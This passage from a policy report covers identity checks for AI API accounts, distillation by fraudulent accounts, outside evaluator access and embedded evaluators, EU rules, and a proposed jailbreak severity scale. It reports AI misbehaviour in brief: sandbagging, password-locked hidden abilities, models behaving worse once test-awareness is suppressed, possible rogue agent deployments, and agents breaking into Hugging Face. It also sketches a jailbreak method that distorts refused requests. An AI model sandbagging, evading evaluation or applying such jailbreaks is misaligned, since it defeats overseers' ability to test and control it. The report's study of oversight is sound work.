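Anthropic also excludes customers by location and ownership. It does not sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese companies had continued to use it, sometimes through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies majority-owned by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. An executive put the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

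Location and ownership are only rough signs of danger. The rule excludes a Chinese-owned maker of kitchen appliances in Germany but allows a company with 40% Chinese ownership, even if Chinese investors have great influence over it. Anthropic says Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, so even a well-meaning customer may still be a risk. A bank would ask an organisation who owns it, but Anthropic's public instructions list a name, address and registration number and don't mention owners. Anthropic may identify owners in other ways.

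| | US banks | Cloud rule proposed in 2024 | General accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove identity | Every new customer | Foreign customers | Customers who want certain products, or whom the company selects |
| Owners of a company | Owners of 25% or more, and one person in control | Foreign beneficial owners | Not on either company's published list of required details |
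| Purpose of the account | Part of the customer's risk profile | Details required only for large training runs | OpenAI may ask |
| Reports to government | Required for suspicious transactions | Required for foreign persons' large training runs | Mostly voluntary |
| Who supervises the checks | Bank examiners and FinCEN | Commerce Department | The company itself |

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

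Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its account controls fail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using the 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to copy Claude's abilities. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network that resold access to Claude without permission managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

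The total averages about 670 exchanges per account. Someone who uses Claude at work every day could reach that within a few months, so the average account would not have stood out by its volume. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts to one another, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Larger cases followed. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

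All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for stricter export controls. The trend is also hard to interpret, because the September figure may include activity Anthropic had already counted in June, and better detection would raise the totals even if copying hadn't increased. But the copying continued after Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes and began asking some users for ID, so checks on selected accounts have evidently not stopped well-funded companies.

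A simple calculation suggests that identity checks are better at reducing cheap, high-volume abuse than at stopping a determined rival. Suppose a check adds $20 to the cost of each fraudulent account. A spammer who earns $5 from each account would give up, but an AI company trying to catch up with a leading model could easily afford the extra $480,000 for 24,000 accounts.

The consequences go beyond lost sales. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so people using the copy could use abilities that Anthropic blocks. Resellers may also have sold their customers' private or commercial data, since ClawBeat's summary mentions companies buying transcripts of users' conversations from them.

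Criminals use resold access too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. It said the attacks were getting cheaper largely because of widely available attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold in a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

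The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models. The value of KYC for API accounts depends heavily on that split, because KYC can't affect a model running on the attacker's own computer. If most attackers depend on resellers, better account checks could raise their costs considerably. If they can switch to an open model that works nearly as well, the same checks would mainly protect providers from fraud.

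Resale defeats a check on the account holder, much as Liam Porr's borrowed access to GPT-3 did. Banks have a similar problem when they process payments for a smaller foreign bank, whose customers they don't know. The law makes them investigate that bank and its controls. The 2024 cloud rule would have required similar checks on authorised resellers, but an illegal reseller has no contract to lose, so the provider has to find its accounts by comparing their behaviour. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This is the nearest equivalent to a suspicious activity report, although Anthropic decides what to send.

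### Privacy, exclusion and small providers

An identity check links a person's legal name to everything they ask. People consult AI systems about illness, debt, sexuality and politics, and they may stop if they think an employer or government could find out. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported such worries as soon as Anthropic announced its checks.

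In reply, Anthropic points out that its contractor Persona holds the ID images, that neither company may use them for marketing or to train models, and that Anthropic opens a record only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This limits what Anthropic's staff see, but the images still exist, and Anthropic will hand over data when the law requires it. Contractors also get hacked. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to contest decisions about their age.

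*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that uses cryptography to prove that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from that issuer, without revealing who they are. A provider could use it to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts. It couldn't use the credential to enforce a ban on particular people or owners, because that requires knowing who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic currently reject digital IDs, so neither offers this kind of anonymity.

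People without documents can't pass the checks. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries in Africa and South Asia. Few of them are likely to use an advanced API, since many also lack internet access. Refugees, people with expired papers and developers in countries the provider doesn't support are more likely to lose access they would have used.

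India lets people without the usual documents open a "small account" at a bank with a photograph and a signature. The balance is capped at 50,000 rupees (several hundred dollars), which makes the account nearly useless to a serious money launderer. OpenAI similarly lets unverified customers keep using their existing models. This works well as long as those models remain useful. If companies require an ID check for every new model and retire the old ones, people without documents will gradually lose access altogether.

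Much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of customers, so small providers pay more per customer. If a compliance officer and the necessary software cost $200,000 a year, a company with 2 million customers would pay 10 cents per customer, while one with 2,000 would pay $100. Commerce's draft would have imposed these higher costs per customer on many small hosting and network companies.

Egan and Heim's threshold avoids this for training, because a provider without thousands of advanced chips can't host a dangerous training run. Exempting small companies is riskier when they resell access to someone else's model. A start-up with three employees can pass thousands of strangers' requests to the strongest model its supplier offers, and the supplier sees only the start-up's account. OpenAI's reviewers refused very open-ended GPT-3 products partly for this reason. A supplier could apply the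 same distinction now. A shop's customer-service assistant that answers only questions about deliveries needs no passport checks, but an app that lets anyone send any request to a leading model should either identify its users or get a less capable model.

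## Access for outside evaluators and researchers

Outsiders have to decide how far to trust an AI provider. If a provider claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, or has never tried to deceive its developers, an outside evaluator usually needs the provider's cooperation to check the claim.

An ordinary account is poorly suited to outside evaluation. Its safeguards are on, so when a request is refused, evaluators can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a classifier blocked the request. The provider may replace the model halfway through a study, or close the account of someone who keeps trying to get past the safeguards. An ordinary account also gives no access to models that the company uses only internally.

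### What each level of access can show

In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager built on Shevlane's idea of structured access by asking how much access safety researchers need. They classified the kinds of access, counted how often published studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers. They found that too little access often limited the research, but that needs varied greatly between fields. A study of political bias may need only a model's answers, while a study of how the model produces them needs access to its internals. They recommended "research APIs" that would give each project the minimum access it requires.

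| Access | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | What does the model do when asked? Do its safeguards stop known attacks? |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Can a little training bring out a hidden ability or remove the safeguards? |
| Activations (the model's internal signals) | Does the model recognise that it is in a test? Does that change its behaviour? |
| Full weights | All of the above, with the evaluator's own tools. Can another team reproduce the result? |
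| Documents and staff | How does the company train, use and monitor the model? Does its private evidence support its public claims? |

Prompting reveals common behaviour much better than rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages a share *p* of its tasks. The chance that an evaluator sees no sabotage in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no sabotage, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But a company that gives its agents a million tasks a week could have up to 1,000 acts of sabotage a week at that rate. Records of real internal use cover far more tasks than an evaluator could run.

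The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. A provider can help evaluators check this by showing them the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that this access allowed assessors of GPT-5 to identify cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that they might otherwise have missed.

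Fine-tuning gives evaluators another way to look for hidden abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then recovered much of the hidden ability by training on a few good examples. Giving people fine-tuning access is also dangerous. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A company that offers evaluators unrestricted fine-tuning therefore needs to vet them about as carefully as it vets security testers.

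Evaluators with access to a model's activations can look for signs that the model suspects it is being tested, and can sometimes suppress those signs. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model then behaved worse in some cases. Outside evaluators could not have done the same through an ordinary API, which doesn't let users read or change activations.

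Full weights give evaluators the most freedom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* cites Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's chief policy officer, as saying that reproducing a test may require full weights. But if the weights leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, the company can't get them back. For most questions, a company can instead let evaluators run experiments on its own computers.

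Even from the weights, outside evaluators can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents, or what it has concluded in private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR received a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

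### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

Until 2026, companies mostly invited evaluators to test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI gave some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, as developers also do for US government testers. But the evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. One of its sample contract clauses treats an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information.

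METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company provided its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

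None of the four companies had the right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. A company that disliked the findings could therefore have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which strengthened the case for earlier and deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like" access to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

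### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

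In its first large assessment under this access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

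Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

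The access led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the private documents mattered. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

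### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each organisation has a defined task, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has much broader access.

| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company | Publishes its findings; Anthropic may redact set categories |
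| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Publishes; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
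| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo has to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

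*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms for six weeks of work from early December. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

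The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because some of the most severe risks may arise before a model is released. Transluce's full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some power over the company will see them even if the public doesn't.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the programme fell short of Sam Altman's September promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches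 Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly, especially after OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn. One of them had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. A short pilot is a reasonable way to find out what goes wrong, but its terms would be harder to defend if they became permanent.

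### Independence, secrecy and security

Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But examiners have legal powers, and the bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also objects to METR's small staff and its social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR has disclosed. OpenAI's pilots also have the weakness that the company decides whether to extend them.

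Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but both still need the company to invite them back. After its early pilot, METR acknowledged that, to keep good working relationships, it had challenged redactions only when they seemed important and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Those concessions were small, but readers can't easily tell if a later evaluator makes larger ones.

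Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails can help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as software companies do with security flaws. Companies may also need to redact evidence of how fast they are automating their research to keep it from competitors, but legislators need that evidence to decide whether to slow the automation down.

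Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of AI evaluation isn't yet developed enough to call it "auditing". Financial auditors apply settled rules, while AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. If evaluators can't publish their evidence, other researchers can't correct their methods. Private access is still useful, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows, but her argument counts against treating an evaluator's approval as a safety certificate.

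Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Working on a company's own equipment keeps secrets off an evaluator's servers but lets the company control the tools.

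Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. European law already has one model, in which a public authority decides which researchers get access.

### Public vetting under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to data held by the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research into "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or children, and into how well platforms reduce them. The procedure for non-public data works as follows:

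1. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision, and for many large platforms that is Ireland's.
2. The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding, can protect the data, needs the data requested, and will publish the results free of charge.
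3. If satisfied, it grants the status of "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the platform a reasoned request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, but only because it lacks the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

The platform can thus object on trade-secret grounds but doesn't make the decision, and the coordinator can still protect the secret by requiring researchers to work in a secure environment. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether METR's evidence falls into a protected category.

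Researchers have been able to apply for non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act since 29 October 2025, after the European Commission adopted detailed rules. National coordinators have 80 working days to decide on an application, so the first decisions weren't due until about late February 2026. The Commission first enforced a simpler duty in the same article, which requires platforms to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine came more than two years after the act began to apply to these companies in 2023, even though the legal right was clear.

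Eighty working days is slow for AI models. An application filed on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 would have been due an answer around the end of September, when Fable 5.1 was already available. Article 40 also covers platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such, and it gives access to data but not to weights or activations. A similar law for AI would need a faster track for researchers the authority has already vetted.

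### Evaluators under the EU code of practice

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

That chapter applies to the most advanced models. As part of their risk assessment, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. Evaluation teams should get enough time and information and, where appropriate, access to internals such as activations.

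After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, their chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They can provide access through an API or on their own premises, so they don't have to share the weights.

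The code also requires evaluators to follow the company's disclosure policy, but the policy can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This is stricter than a private agreement in which the company negotiates each delay. However, the code leaves "adequate" vague, and the company still picks the evaluators. The code probably also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones METR and Apollo most want to examine.

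### Safe harbours for uninvited testers

Most researchers will never get an invitation from a company. They test public models with ordinary accounts, and often have to break the terms of service. For example, finding out whether a model will produce racist abuse means asking for it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce frames from films.

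In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test AI systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure and privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such testing. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against account closures. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

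Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. Several protected conventional security research, such as looking for a way into the company's servers, but not research into a model's harmful answers. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests of its API but did not explicitly promise legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

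Companies that signed the EU code may not retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they admit. This protection doesn't cover evaluators who deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. A graduate student with a personal account might not qualify as an admitted evaluator, and would still depend on the company's own policy for protection.

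Companies give up little by promising not to sue researchers, because they rarely sue them anyway. Researchers would benefit more from a promise not to close their accounts, but this is harder to give because attackers would also claim its protection. If universities vouched for researchers, that would solve much of this problem, but it would leave out independent testers, as happens in biology.

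## How law, contracts and standards support the cases

Most current access schemes are based on private contracts. The main exception is the US government's choice of trusted partners, which is based on an executive order and a secret framework.

| Scheme | Who sets the rule | Who checks identity | What evidence counts | Who audits | After a breach | A refused applicant can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
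| OpenAI's Daybreak tiers | OpenAI | Persona, then OpenAI for companies | Photo ID, or company details, security skill and planned work | OpenAI | Lose access | Sometimes retry, but staff can't overturn a failed ID check |
| OpenAI's biology tier | OpenAI | OpenAI | Affiliation, research purpose, attested controls | OpenAI, by asking for documents | Lose access without a refund and cover third-party claims | Find no appeal in the published terms |
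| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government in the review for the top tier | ID, registration, certificates, past work, attested controls | Anthropic | Lose some or all access | Keep a lower tier and reapply after seven days |
| US trusted partners | White House and agencies | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Do nothing under the order |
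| Ordinary accounts at both companies | Each company | The company or its contractor | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie or company records | The company | Lose the account | Ask Anthropic's staff for a review, or keep OpenAI's existing models |
| Embedded evaluators | The AI company, by agreement | The AI company | Expertise, as the company judges it | The AI company, by checking drafts for secrets | Lose access | Test public models with an ordinary account |

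In five of these schemes, the company that owns the model writes the rules and decides what happens when someone breaks them. When researchers seek platform data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a public authority decides instead.

### What a provider gets from a contract

A warranty is a customer's guarantee that a statement is true, and it means the provider does not have to prove misuse. Suppose a laboratory tells OpenAI that a named person watches for insider threats, and the post then stays vacant for a year. OpenAI can treat this as a breach even if nobody has misused the model, because the promise on its biology form covers the customer's whole time in the programme.

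An audit right would let the provider test such a promise before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's biology addendum lets the company ask for documents but gives it no express right to visit the laboratory, interview staff or copy login records. A customer that needs the model will usually cooperate, but one that has already misused it can stop using it and refuse to hand over its records. A better clause would require customers to keep their records for a year or two after leaving and show them to an independent auditor on request.

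An indemnity is worth no more than the customer can pay. Under OpenAI's biology terms, if a thief uses a small biotechnology firm's login and a victim wins $50 million from OpenAI, the firm owes OpenAI the whole sum. But if the firm has only $3 million, the risk of losses above that amount gives it little further reason to be careful. OpenAI could also require customers to carry insurance, if insurers were willing to sell it.

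The right to end access is the provider's strongest remedy because it doesn't require a court. The provider can shut the account within seconds and argue about the contract later. That prevents further misuse, but a customer who has already obtained an attack program or a protein design keeps it.

### Strangers, foreign customers and governments

A thief with a stolen key has not agreed to the provider's contract, and neither have the people who buy access from an illegal reseller. Someone hurt in an attack that uses such access can't normally sue under that contract and has to rely on the general law of negligence or a special statute.

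Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and providers partly solve this by getting more parties to sign. If an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application. Customers who reach its models through Google Cloud's agent platform must accept a separate safety addendum and switch on data sharing with Anthropic. A firm that builds Claude into a defensive security product must get approval for that product, accept a partner addendum and keep data retention on. The firm's own customers don't have to sign anything with Anthropic, but the product must be designed so that they can't direct the model or see its raw output.

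Enforcement abroad is slower. A foreign court decides under its own law whether to recognise an American judgment. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce, because more than 170 countries, including China, have agreed under the 1958 New York Convention to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. The provider still has to find assets worth seizing. A customer's own government may also order it to break the contract, for example by handing the model's answers to a security service, and few local courts would punish the customer for obeying. For most foreign customers, then, the provider's practical remedy is to cut off their access.

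Even that remedy may be limited against a government customer. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids US officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a federal agency generally can't accept an open-ended indemnity. Standard federal purchasing terms also generally require a supplier to keep performing during a dispute. A company that wants to stop a federal agency from misusing its model should therefore negotiate, before it signs, an express right to suspend service.

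An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its business elsewhere, but the government can also retaliate as a regulator. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes how the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's Pentagon contract, and then went to court to defend the designation.

### What security and identity standards certify

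ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation identifies information security risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. An outside body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which usually lasts three years with yearly visits in between. The organisation chooses which of its parts the certificate covers. A bank could certify its payments centre and leave out the laboratory where its testers use a powerful model, so a provider needs to check the certificate's scope.

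SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, written to criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report, which Anthropic asks for, also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type II report can list failures and still give a favourable opinion. For instance, the accountant may give one after finding that the company closed only 22 of 25 departed employees' accounts on time. The other three accounts should concern a provider that worries about borrowed access, because someone could have used them after the employees left.

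Anthropic accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, from an in-house testing team. Such an applicant can therefore qualify without an outside audit of its controls.

CREST, an international non-profit, accredits security testing firms and examines individual testers. Its accreditation is more relevant than a general security certificate because it covers people whose job is to attack systems. But the skill a tester demonstrates by passing a hacking exam would also make misuse more effective, and the exam can't show which systems the tester will attack later.

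The US standards institute NIST publishes three identity assurance levels, which grade how confident a service can be about who someone is. The lowest requires some evidence of identity and a basic check that it belongs to the applicant. The second requires stronger evidence and more rigorous checking. The third requires a session with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a fingerprint or facial image. NIST grades logins on a separate scale, which covers hardware keys because they protect an account after the identity check. Neither Anthropic's cyber programme nor OpenAI's biology form specifies a NIST level. If they did, other providers would know how much they could rely on the check.

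None of these standards certifies that a user should have a dangerous capability. An auditor can examine a firm's procedures, and an examiner can test a person's skill, but suitability also depends on the target, the project and the model. A certificate issued in January cannot reflect what a model released in June can do. Proof of identity does not show that a person can be trusted with the capability either, since Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax attacks, could presumably have proved his identity at the highest level.

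The Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, comes closer to certifying suitability. Its approvals cover particular pathogens, places and activities, and the government separately clears the people involved. An equivalent for AI would have to approve a named team for specified work with models of a specified capability, and repeat the assessment as models improved.

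### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

The standards above describe users and their employers, but the June dispute over Fable 5 showed that there was no standard for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic had no agreed way to tell officials how serious Amazon's technique was, and there was no agreed threshold at which officials should act. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

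Developers need a scale for rating jailbreaks because they can't promise to prevent every one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Attackers have also become more efficient. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, explains a method that Britain's AI Security Institute developed in February. The attacker takes a batch of forbidden requests that the model refuses and distorts their text until some get through. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion, adjusting the attack text to keep the success rate high, until the jailbreak works on readable requests. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

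Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4, Critical. A reviewer scores four things:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
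4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The reviewer adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores fits that aim if each score is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and works on ten times as many targets would then count as a hundred times as serious.

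Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a hosted model write working attacks on one family of office routers. The prompt speeds up experts considerably, though they have to discard some failures, and it works within two or three tries. The researcher needed months to find it and reports it in confidence in March. Someone posts it online in May, and by December free tools can write the same attacks. In this illustration, each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and totals of 1–4 are Low, 5–8 Medium, 9–12 High and 13–16 Critical.

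| | March | May | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | – |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | – |
| Total | 7 | 11 | – |
| Level | Medium | High | CJS-0 |

A reviewer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. If the model had found a critical new flaw in routers used worldwide, the reviewer could rate the March report High or Critical even though the technique was narrow and secret.

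The drop in December follows Anthropic's own example. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in software that many programs use to keep logs. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that makes a model find it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. IT Brief New Zealand points out that the same model behaviour gets a different rating because the baseline has changed.

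A moving baseline helps a developer decide which report to handle first. It is less useful for judging whether the industry is safe, because if ten models had equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would look harmless. It also favours Anthropic in the June dispute. If, as Anthropic says, other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the technique that led to the export controls would have scored at or near zero. CNAS, which has no such stake, would also give a low rating to a jailbreak that unlocks only abilities available elsewhere.

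CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, records whether a jailbreak lasts for one answer, a longer conversation or an agent's whole task. The British institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. Depth is worth adding to the draft because an agent that stays jailbroken for a hundred steps can carry out an attack itself. CNAS also wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to run a permanent process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing the jailbreaks on several companies' models and matching the response to their severity.

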